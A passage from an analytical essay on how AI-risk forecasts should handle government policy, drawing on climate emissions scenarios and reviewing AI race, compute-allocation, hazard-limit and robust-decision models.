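Forecasters can deal with this by conditioning on the warning sign too. In the example of the 1,000 futures, they would estimate the risk as 40% with a pause and 60% without one if AI looks dangerous, and as 5% and 10% if it looks safe. Averaging each pair over all futures gives the correct effect of 11 points. Dynomight distrusts this method because it works only if forecasters condition on every common cause of the policy and the outcome. They must also not condition on the policy's consequences. If a pause works by preventing accidents, for example, comparing only futures with the same number of accidents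 would hide its benefit.

Unlike markets, interviewers can ask experts directly about a policy's effect: "Suppose a government imposed this pause for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looked. How much would the risk change?" The Forecasting Research Institute's listed work includes forecasts of what different policies would achieve, and McCaslin and colleagues describe a stage after the trees in which experts predict which policies would lower risk most and at what cost. Such answers are hard to score because a government either pauses or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Interviewers could at least test the same experts on small policies that regulators assign at random, and give more weight to those who predict the effects well.

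## What has climate forecasting learned about policy assumptions?

Climate forecasters have dealt with uncertain policy for decades. Warming by 2100 depends mainly on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which depends on government policy. Researchers have left policy out of their forecasts, held it fixed, asked experts to predict it, and built models that generate it. They still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to future policies.

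### Should emissions scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios for emissions in the 21st century. None included specific climate policies or came with a probability. The IPCC considered scenarios suitable for systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or poorly understood.

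The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought the scenarios left out what governments most needed to know. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people must assess how likely dangerous warming is before they can combat it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. They argued that future emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and that such choices don't have probabilities a scientist could measure.

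This resembles Levi's objection to predicting one's own decisions. But no reader of an IPCC report controls the world's emissions, so a Dutch engineer planning a sea wall, for example, can sensibly ask how likely China is to close its coal plants.

IPCC (2007) later summed up the two positions. Schneider's side argued that if experts didn't supply probabilities, decision-makers would inevitably make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias. The other side replied that precise probabilities would misrepresent how little anyone knows, because climate change involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that researchers don't know, or can't agree on, how the whole system works.

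Schneider's side was right that decision-makers would assign their own probabilities if they were given none. From 2010 the US government estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide by averaging over five emissions scenarios. According to *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), the scenarios came without probabilities, and officials weighted them equally. Only one of the five included future climate policy, so the weights implied an 80% chance of no new climate policy. The government never explained the weights, and probably nobody involved would have defended that figure.

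### Baselines with the policy added separately

The next generation of scenarios separated climate policy from other assumptions. Researchers wrote five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, stories about population, economic growth and technology up to 2100. One describes a turn towards sustainability, another a world of regional rivalry, and another rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) explain in *A new scenario framework for climate change research* that the pathways exclude climate policy by definition, so that researchers can add a policy and measure its effect. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its AI scenarios for the same reason.

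A researcher then adds a "shared climate policy assumption", which specifies the goals, such as a limit on emissions, and the instruments for reaching them, such as a carbon tax. It also specifies the obstacles, such as a group of countries staying out of any treaty for several decades. The obstacles can matter as much as the goal. Two researchers might start from the same pathway and aim for the same limit on warming, but get very different costs because one assumed a global carbon market and the other a patchwork of national schemes. Some targets may be impossible to meet with a patchwork.

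It is often hard to say which policies are climate policies. Kriegler and colleagues ask whether a government would adopt the policy if it weren't trying to deal with climate change. A government might require utilities to buy some renewable electricity anyway, to make the country less dependent on imported fuel, and the rule would then belong in the pathway. If the government tightened the rule to cut emissions, the tightening would belong in the policy assumption. They admit that some cases need an ad hoc judgement. In a forecast of what AI safety policy can achieve, the same test would put American chip export controls in the background, because their purpose is to hold back China, even though they also affect how fast AI develops.

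A baseline with no climate policy also ignores policies that already exist. By 2014, European companies were paying for their emissions, so such a baseline was inaccurate before anyone used it. Kriegler and colleagues suggested a minimal "existing policy" assumption to fix this, but that raised the questions of whether to count a law that only promises measures for later and what happens when a policy expires.

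They also say that a policy assumption should fit its pathway. For example, a world of regional rivalry could hardly have a global carbon market. But they make an exception for an "idealized policy", which may not fit the pathway and which researchers use only for comparison with a realistic policy. The wise American government in *AI 2040* is a similar device.

The Centre for Future Generations lists the climate pathways among the inspirations for its AI scenarios, along with Shell's energy scenarios and Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". Its team began as the pathways' developers did, by listing forces that might shape the future. It listed 25 and cut them to nine. The pathways also prompted the team to consider inequality and how capable governments are. But unlike the pathways, the Centre's scenarios don't separate policy from other assumptions. They include a question about an international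 agreement alongside technical ones, such as whether AI agents can do useful work. A reader therefore can't easily test a different policy in one of the Centre's futures, which is what the climate pathways were designed to allow.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate models take so much computing time that modelling groups can run only a few standard emissions paths. In the early 2010s they had four, called Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. The lowest two, RCP2.6 and RCP4.5, required climate policy. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy and a large expansion of coal.

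Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, reports that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate damage had focused on RCP8.5, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". RCP8.5 was an extreme case even among futures without climate policy, but the phrase suggests the likely result if nobody makes a serious effort to cut emissions. Readers who took the label literally assumed both that governments would do nothing and that everything else would go badly.

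In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label "business as usual" was misleading. A month earlier, Hausfather had written that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming. Several colleagues were unimpressed. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasts the 3°C estimate with the 3–5°C that people usually cited from IPCC projections, and points out that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on Hausfather's earlier piece. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, didn't object to dropping the term, which the last IPCC report had already suggested, but didn't find the point very substantive.

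Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario itself in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that RCP8.5 matched total emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The first finding covers only 15 years, so it is a weak test of the coal expansion that the scenario assumes for the rest of the century. In the second, RCP8.5 was the best match only because the other scenarios were further off. Compared with one projection of current policies, its total emissions by 2050 were about 235 billion tonnes too high, while those in RCP4.5 were about 386 billion tonnes too low. Critics replied that two scenarios from the newer set fitted better than SSP5-8.5, that set's version of RCP8.5.

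Schmidt was right that dropping a phrase doesn't change the science, but the phrase had misdescribed the scenario's policy assumptions. An accurate label matters even more when a scenario has no probability, because readers have only the label to judge it by.

### Starting from current policy

In 2026 climate modellers replaced the whole set of emissions scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) explains that the new set has no baseline without climate policy. All seven scenarios start from existing policies.

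In the "Medium" scenario, governments keep the policies they had in 2025 and add nothing. The modellers counted only policies that governments are carrying out, not pledges without laws behind them. In "High", governments roll back existing policies and emissions are as high as the modellers find plausible. In the other five scenarios, governments do more, either soon or after a long delay. Van Vuuren and colleagues insist that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium is not the most likely future.

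AI forecasters could use a scenario like High. They tend to treat "no new policy" as the pessimistic end of the range, but governments can also remove existing rules, as the US government did with its reporting requirement for large training runs.

Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The new High scenario gives 3.3°C of warming by 2100 and the new Medium scenario gives 2.9°C, compared with about 4.7°C for the old SSP5-8.5. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, says in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C, because scientists aren't sure how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

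Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) estimate that policy and clean technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. In the version of *On the death of RCP8.5* that Skeptical Science also published, they get this figure by comparing the current path with the average of many scenarios without climate policy, which is about 3.5°C. The current path is about 1.7°C below RCP8.5, but they argue that policy and technology did not prevent the other 1°C, because it was never likely. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly where the world was heading, but they consider the average easier to defend as a baseline than RCP8.5.

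These figures illustrate Ord's distinction between lowering a risk and lowering an estimate of it. Someone who used RCP8.5 as the baseline would credit policy and technology with more than twice their actual effect. An AI forecaster who compares a treaty with the worst future without one will make the same mistake.

Mann also had reason to worry about how people would use the correction. When the new scenarios came out, President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, replied that modellers get a new set of scenarios for every round of modelling and had planned this one for years. Both the exaggerated label and its withdrawal misled people, which is a good reason to label a no-response scenario properly from the start.

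### Asking experts to include policy

None of these scenarios provided the emissions forecast that the US government needed to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with a small extra pulse of emissions, and compare the damage. The extra damage depends on how hot the world would be without the pulse. Rennert and colleagues therefore argue that the first run should use the best estimate of future emissions, accounting for every future climate policy except the one that officials are evaluating.

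Their team, led by the American research institute Resources for the Future, put the question to ten experts whom other specialists had nominated. The team first tested each expert on questions whose answers it already knew, so that it could give more weight to those with better judgement. The experts then estimated emissions in 2050, 2100, 2150, 2200 and 2300. For each date they gave a minimum, a maximum, a median, and the values they thought emissions had a 5% and a 95% chance of staying below. The team called this case "Evolving Policies", because the answers had to reflect what each expert expected governments to do. The experts could see how much warming their figures implied and revise them.

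The experts also gave separate estimates of carbon dioxide emissions for five different paths of economic growth. They thought slow growth would reduce emissions but make governments less ambitious about the climate and delay the switch to clean energy. Several thought fast growth would raise emissions until at least 2050 and then probably lead to rapid decarbonisation. Policy therefore responded to events in these forecasts, although the experts left the rule for how it responded implicit.

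The team combined the answers into 10,000 possible paths. In the median path, emissions fall by roughly half by 2100 and the world warms by nearly 2.6°C. There is about a 20% chance of staying below 2°C. SSP5-8.5 has higher emissions than 99% of the paths until the middle of the next century.

Assuming average economic growth, the experts' median estimates of emissions in 2050 ranged from 15 to 45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or from a cut of more than half to a rise of more than 30%. They often gave the same reasons for very different estimates. Grübler and Nakicenovic could fairly say that a single distribution built from such answers looks more certain than it should.

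The paths are also unrealistically smooth, because the method picks a percentile at random for each path and keeps it there for almost three centuries. If fossil fuel emissions start high relative to what the experts expected for that rate of growth, they stay high. The method therefore leaves out futures in which governments neglect the problem for decades and then panic. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply it to AI.

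The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless adopted the projections in 2023. In its replies to reviewers, the EPA (2023) says the projections account for the likelihood of future policies to cut emissions. According to the agency's full report, in a copy from the US Department of Energy (2024), Canada's government had already recommended the same values to all its departments. The official case for new regulations in both countries was therefore based partly on ten people's expectations about future politics.

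National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) compares the new baseline, with about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted between 2000 and 2300, with the old average of 17,195 billion. Despite the lower emissions, the estimated damage from a tonne emitted in 2050 rose from $85 to $310. The EPA had also updated its climate model, its estimates of damage and its method of valuing future losses, and the article complains that the agency never showed how much each change contributed. The complaint is fair, because when a forecaster changes the policy assumption along with everything else, readers can't tell how much the policy assumption affected the result.

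### Letting the model produce the policy

Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, took a different approach and built a model in which climate policy is endogenous. They held a four-day workshop to collect feedback effects from psychology, economics, law and other fields, checked the evidence for each, and kept eight. Simplified, each year in the model goes like this:

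1. People experience the weather, which depends on how much the world has warmed and on chance. In some runs they compare it with the past eight years only, so they get used to the heat.
2. Some people change their minds about climate policy, because of the weather or because of what their friends think. Supporters may count a hot year as stronger evidence than opponents do.
3. If enough people want a change, governments raise or lower the price of carbon. An earlier change can make the next one easier, as when Texas's new wind companies began lobbying for more support, or harder, if it provokes the fossil fuel industry.
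4. A higher carbon price reduces emissions, and clean technology gets cheaper as more people use it. The rest of the world follows the rich countries after a delay.

The remaining emissions warm the simulated planet, and the next year begins. The model calculates the carbon price for 2050 rather than taking it as an input. That price can fall below zero, which amounts to a subsidy for pollution.

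Nobody knows how strong most of these effects are, so the team used historical data to rule out some of the possible values and then ran the model 100,000 times with different combinations of the rest. The results fell into five clusters, with warming in 2100 ranging from 1.8°C to 3.6°C. Much of the variation came from how people perceive climate change, how cheap and effective clean technology becomes, and how readily political institutions respond to public opinion. In most runs, emissions cuts accelerated, and emissions ended up well below the path expected without climate policy.

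The 100,000 runs don't make this a reliable forecast of policy. How often each kind of future appears depends on which values the team allowed, and the data only partly constrained those values. The team also assumed that other countries would follow the rich ones. One study in the EPA's full report offers some evidence for this, finding that when a country puts a price on carbon, others become more likely to do so. But the runs are useful for identifying which factors matter. A forecaster who had considered only technology and elections would have missed the effect of people getting used to hot weather.

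The table compares the main approaches. The estimates come from different years and different climate models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Forecast or scenario | What it assumes about climate policy | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | None | About 4.7°C |
| High (2026) | Governments roll back existing policies | 3.3°C |
| Medium (2026) | Governments keep their 2025 policies and add nothing | 2.9°C |
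| Rennert and colleagues | Whatever ten experts expect | Nearly 2.6°C (median) |
| Moore and colleagues | Whatever the model produces | 1.8–3.6°C across five clusters |

Replacing SSP5-8.5 with a realistic baseline changes the estimate far more than replacing frozen policy with expected policy, partly because so much climate policy already exists. A forecaster who assumed in 1990 that policy would not change would have missed nearly all of that policy.

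Van Vuuren and colleagues knew about both attempts but still gave their scenarios no probabilities, because such estimates depend on subjective judgements that "are not widely shared across the community". Yet they make some such judgements themselves. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, exclude SSP5-8.5 because it fails that test, and expect people to consider their highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. A quarter of a century after Schneider's article, climate modellers will say that one future is less likely than another but not by how much, so anyone who needs a probability, as the US government did, still has to get it elsewhere.

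### Why AI forecasters can copy only part of this

Climate forecasters have decades of emissions data, all measured in tonnes, while AI forecasters disagree about what to measure and get some of their best evidence from company reports with the important parts redacted. Climate forecasters have less of an advantage in forecasting policy. Their record of past policy is longer than the few years available for AI, but Rennert and colleagues warn that history is a poor guide to future emissions, because future policies may be unlike any that governments have tried.

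Energy systems also change slowly enough for researchers to keep up. The previous set of climate scenarios took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the first emissions figures to the final model runs, and by then several of the projected years had already passed. That delay was inconvenient but tolerable in a forecast for 2100. Leading AI forecasters, however, moved some of their dates by more than a year between August and November 2026. A panel like Rennert's on AI could be out of date before its organisers finished combining the answers.

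The biggest difference is that climate forecasters can use physics to calculate warming from emissions, within a range. For the High scenario, that range is 2.6°C to 4.4°C. Political uncertainty therefore affects only their forecast of emissions. AI forecasters have no equivalent model for calculating how much danger would remain under a given policy. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk are personal judgements, and so is any estimate of how likely each response is. An expert survey could improve the forecast of the response but leave the risk given that response as uncertain as before.

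Even Moore and colleagues' model would need structural changes to work for AI. In their model, technical progress helps climate policy succeed, because cheaper solar panels make it easier to cut emissions. Progress in AI could make policy harder to enforce. If training a dangerous system becomes cheaper every year, more people can afford to do it in secret, and a limit that inspectors could enforce in 2027 may be unenforceable by 2030.

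## How can a model let policy respond to events?

In Moore and colleagues' climate model, shifts in public opinion change the carbon price. AI forecasters have mostly tried simpler methods. In the simplest, the user enters the policy by hand, so it doesn't respond to anything.

### Typing in a cut

The AI Futures Project's main forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), at first left out the time companies need to retrain their AI with each new method. Since August 2026, it has simulated these training runs, which require computing power, so a user can enter a cut in computing power and see the resulting delay.

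The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the same month, tests two rules this way. The first requires companies that have reached the Automated Coder to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable, and the group adds another 5% because some safety discoveries also improve capabilities. The second rule lets companies use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In the post's projection charts, progress is faster under the nine-month rule than under the first rule initially, and slower later.

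For a delay in months, we can use a simpler equation. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a "takeoff" from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff and assumes:

pace of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Here F is how capable AI already is, φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of that capability, K is the company's total computing power and x is the share it spends on making AI more capable. K doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. Since φ depends only on F, every route through the takeoff needs the same total amount of √(x × K), added up over the months. If the takeoff lasts T months, this means:

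√x × (2^(T/12) − 1) = the same number for every x

At full speed, x is 50% and T is 18, so the number is about 1.29. We can then solve for T at any other share. Gan's paper gives the 50% and 7.7% rows below, and we calculated the rest from the equation.

| Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | None |
| 25% | 22 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 28 months | 10 months |
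| 7.7% | 30 months | 12 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 15 months |

Halving the research share delays the end by only four months. The AI Futures Project's spending rule corresponds to the 10% row, so it would delay the end by about ten months.

The square root is a guess. If progress were proportional to computing power, the delay in the 10% row would be 13 months instead of 10. The growth of computing power matters more. With no growth, an 18-month takeoff would stretch to 40 months at a 10% share. Gan assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate whatever the rule. But investors might well spend less on a company that can't use most of its chips for research, and the delay would then be longer than the table shows.

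Other models also take policy as an external input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats computing power and human labour as inputs supplied by the modeller. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users choose policy interventions. The E in its name, for "endogenous", refers to growth and the AI transition, not the policies.

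All these models assume that an institution adopts the policy on the chosen date and that companies obey. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a slower pace today with essentially no further preparation. A commenter on its post disagreed, estimating that an enforceable rule would take four to six years because Congress would have to pass a law and fund an agency, the agency would spend one or two years consulting on the details, and companies would then take it to court. Another replied that Congress has passed laws within days in emergencies, such as after 9/11. Past laws give some data on these delays, so a user could at least enter a plausible starting date, but nobody can yet check how a company would progress on a tenth of its computing power after automating its own coding.

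### A limit on danger

A fixed spending rule provides most of its extra time too early, while AI is less capable. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time near the end. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months.

The group's preferred rule therefore limits the danger itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. This makes policy endogenous, like the thermostat, because a company would have to slow down only when its AI wasn't safe enough.

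Gan simulates such a limit by writing the danger at any moment as:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe. Part of it, h, comes from having an AI of a given capability in use. The other part, k, comes from each step to a more capable AI. S is what safety researchers have learned so far, and it reduces both parts. A slowdown during which nobody learns anything about safety increases the total risk, because each step is as dangerous as before and the AI already in use poses a risk for more months.

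Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on danger and a delay of no more than a year, about the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if the US halted. Without safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's limit allows, so a company would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17. It would have 30 months: the original 18 plus the year of delay. It would therefore miss one of the two targets if safety research were less than 57% as productive as in Gan's central estimate.

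Gan chose that central estimate to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a good limit would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan says that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

The calculation also assumes that companies are very obedient. In one of Gan's plans, a company does only safety research for a year and then repeats its original path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the original path takes only an eighth of it. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as expected, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But the company also spends all its remaining computing power on safety, so its customers get nothing for two and a half years. A company would very likely resist this. In a less disruptive version, with seven and a half months of learning, customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years,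 but this version works only if safety research is as productive as in Gan's central estimate.

Under a limit on danger, policy also responds only to the assessors' estimate of the danger. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors for lower estimates, and admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure.

### What would companies choose for themselves?

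In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams decide how careful to be as they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each of the n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

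A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers didn't know how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount d.

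- Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by d. This costs it d/n.

If the gain is larger, every team cuts its precautions further. They stop when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

s = μ/(e × n)

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n)

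If the first formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. These are some results when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Each team in the top row takes the precautions that suit it best given what the others do. The result is a disaster four times out of five, even though no team wants one or misjudges the risk.

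The model doesn't include governments, but we can represent some policies by changing its parameters. Merging projects lowers the number of teams (n), and an agreement to share the benefits of AI lowers the enmity between them (e). Publishing each team's capability is risky in the model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if all teams know each other's capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. But the model has no regulator who could use the published information to stop a dangerous project, so it isn't a fair test of transparency laws.

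We can count the teams, but nobody has measured enmity or μ. If Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, it might dislike its rivals less than people think, expect skill to matter more than haste, or care about something the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that one team's capability doesn't depend on another's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the US, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If that's right, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the US would risk less by being careful than it would in a race between independent teams.

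### When does regulating a race do harm?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study a race in which developers copy whoever is doing better. A developer can follow safety procedures or ignore them. Ignoring them makes it v times as fast, but brings a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. (The paper calls the speed s, which we have already used for safety.)

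When the prize is close, it matters far more than any income along the way. Call the value of an equal share of the prize 1. Two safe developers get 1 each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner but may lose everything, so each gets v × (1 − p) on average. Both would be better off safe if this is below 1, that is, if:

p > 1 − 1/v

That doesn't mean they will be safe. If only one developer ignores safety, it wins the whole prize, worth 2 × v × (1 − p) on average, and the safe one gets nothing. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. Being safe then earns an average of ½, and being unsafe earns 1.5 × v × (1 − p). Safety spreads only if it earns more, which requires:

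p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of a setback | What developers do | What would be best for them | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignore safety | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety | Follow it | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Follow safety | Follow it | None |

With a 60% chance of a setback, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each, and a rule that made both develop safely would raise this to 1. With a 20% chance, they get 1.2 each, and the same rule would lower this to 1. Regulation helps over a wider range as more developers join, because it becomes more likely that at least one will ignore safety and win.

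If the prize is far away, income along the way matters more and safe behaviour tends to spread by itself. Han and colleagues find that developers can then be too careful, and that they would be better off with less monitoring when setbacks are unlikely.

These results depend on who is harmed by a setback. In the main model only the careless developer is harmed, and in an extension the other developers are too. The paper measures "social welfare" as the average benefit to the developers, so it leaves out the public's losses. A 20% chance that a company's own product fails may be worth taking for a faster result. The same risk is harder to justify when the failure is a disaster that kills people outside the race, and counting those people would lower the level of risk at which regulation starts to help. The finding that regulation can do harm therefore applies much better to ordinary commercial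 risks than to an AI takeover.

To use the table, a regulator would need to know v and p and be able to enforce the rule. Han and colleagues used a theoretical model because data on the AI race are hard to get. A regulator would have the same difficulty, and might impose a rule below 33% believing that it helped.

### A planner who always chooses well

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell consider a much longer period, and a society that can decide as one how much to spend on safety. In the original 2020 version by Aschenbrenner, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is:

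hazard = a × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the amount people consume and H is the amount of safety they produce, such as better monitoring or vaccines. ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, β measures how strongly safety lowers it, and *a* sets the overall level of danger.

Humanity's chance of surviving forever is e^(−total hazard), where the total is the sum of the hazard over all future years. This chance is above zero only if the total is finite, which requires the hazard to fall fast enough. If the hazard is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and shrinks steadily by 2% a year, the total is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

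According to the equation, the hazard shrinks steadily if β times the growth rate of safety is greater than ε times the growth rate of consumption. If society always divides its resources in the same proportions, safety and consumption grow at the same rate, so the hazard shrinks only if β is greater than ε. If ε is greater, people can survive only by spending a growing share of their resources on safety.

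In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that a wise planner would spend more on safety as society got richer, because richer people gain less from consuming a bit more and have a better future to lose. The hazard then rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In his original paper, Aschenbrenner warns that even a perfect planner may be unable to avoid a catastrophe if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

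*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that stopping technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. With faster progress, protective technology can arrive sooner, and people can sooner become rich enough to care more about safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

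The second part of the argument depends on the government responding. If ε is greater than β and nobody increases the share spent on safety, the hazard grows with the economy and the total hazard has no limit. A late response limits the total, but leaves it higher than an immediate response would. Suppose the earlier hazard of 1% a year grows by 2% a year for 30 years before policy makes it shrink by 2% a year. These figures are also invented. The total hazard is then 0.41 from the years of waiting plus 0.91 from the years after, and the chance of catastrophe is 73%, compared with 39% if the government responds immediately. Most of the total hazard comes after the government starts to act, because the annual hazard is higher by then.

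Assuming a planner is another way of assuming ideal governance, because policy in this model always responds to events correctly and on time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that something such as a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. A commenter in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects more strongly that countries spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may go on doing so however rich they become. Armstrong and his co-authors' model supports this, since its formula for safety doesn't depend on how rich the teams are.

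Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions the growing share of spending on health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But people mostly buy healthcare to protect themselves, whereas preventing extinction benefits everyone. Clean energy is a closer comparison, although it concerns a danger that people had decades to notice. An 18-month takeoff would leave little time for societies to get richer before they had to spend on safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the best plan generally puts more of the safety spending early in the takeoff, because what researchers learn early protects people from then on.

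### Choosing without agreed probabilities

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of RAND, set out a method for people who can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. It is now known as Robust Decision Making. Instead of looking for the best policy in the most likely future, analysts look for one that does reasonably well in most of them:

1. List the levers (what the decision-maker can do), the uncertainties (what they can't control) and a way to measure success. Choose a model that connects them.
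2. Run each policy through a large number of futures, with different combinations of the uncertainties.
3. Find the futures in which each policy fails, and work out what they have in common.
4. Change the policy to deal with those failures, and run everything again.

Analysts often measure failure as regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a government chooses how long to limit AI training. The first number in each cell is the total loss, including both disasters and the benefits people miss because of delays, and the number in brackets is the regret. A real analysis would use thousands of futures rather than three.

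| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and the rival slows down too | AI is dangerous and the rival speeds up | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 (0) | 80 (60) | 70 (10) | 60 |
| Six-month limit | 10 (10) | 50 (30) | 60 (0) | 30 |
| Two-year limit | 30 (30) | 20 (0) | 95 (35) | 35 |
| Renewable limit | 12 (12) | 25 (5) | 62 (2) | 12 |

At first the government can choose only from the top three policies. Each is best in one future, so none is clearly best without probabilities for those futures. A cautious government might use minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the six-month limit, with a largest regret of 30.

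The six-month limit does badly when the rival also slows down, because it ends while more time would still be useful, and the two-year limit does badly when the rival speeds up. So the government adds inspections and renews the six-month limit only if the rival is also slowing down. The inspections make the outcome slightly worse in all three futures, and the new policy isn't the best in any of them, but the largest regret falls to 12.

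Probabilities can be added at the end. If the two dangerous futures are equally likely, the renewable limit has a lower expected loss than no limit when the chance that AI is dangerous is above about 28%. People who put that chance at 40% and 90% don't need to settle their disagreement, since they would choose the same policy. Someone who puts it at 5% would still prefer no limit, and the method gives them no reason to change their mind.

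A weakness of regret is that it depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose a strict treaty is added, with losses of 40, 0 and 100. Because it has no loss in the middle future, every other policy's regret there rises by 20. The largest regret is now 50 for the six-month limit and 35 for the two-year limit, which reverses their order even though their losses are the same as before. The renewable limit still comes first, at 25, but a lobbyist could sometimes change the result by adding a policy that nobody intends to adopt.

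Some people already use parts of this approach for AI. The Centre for Future Generations recommends testing policies against a range of its scenarios to find policies that work across that range. In the same paper on computing power, Gan uses minimax regret to choose how a company should divide it before anyone knows how safety research works. Committing to a fixed division loses little in the cases Gan tests, unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

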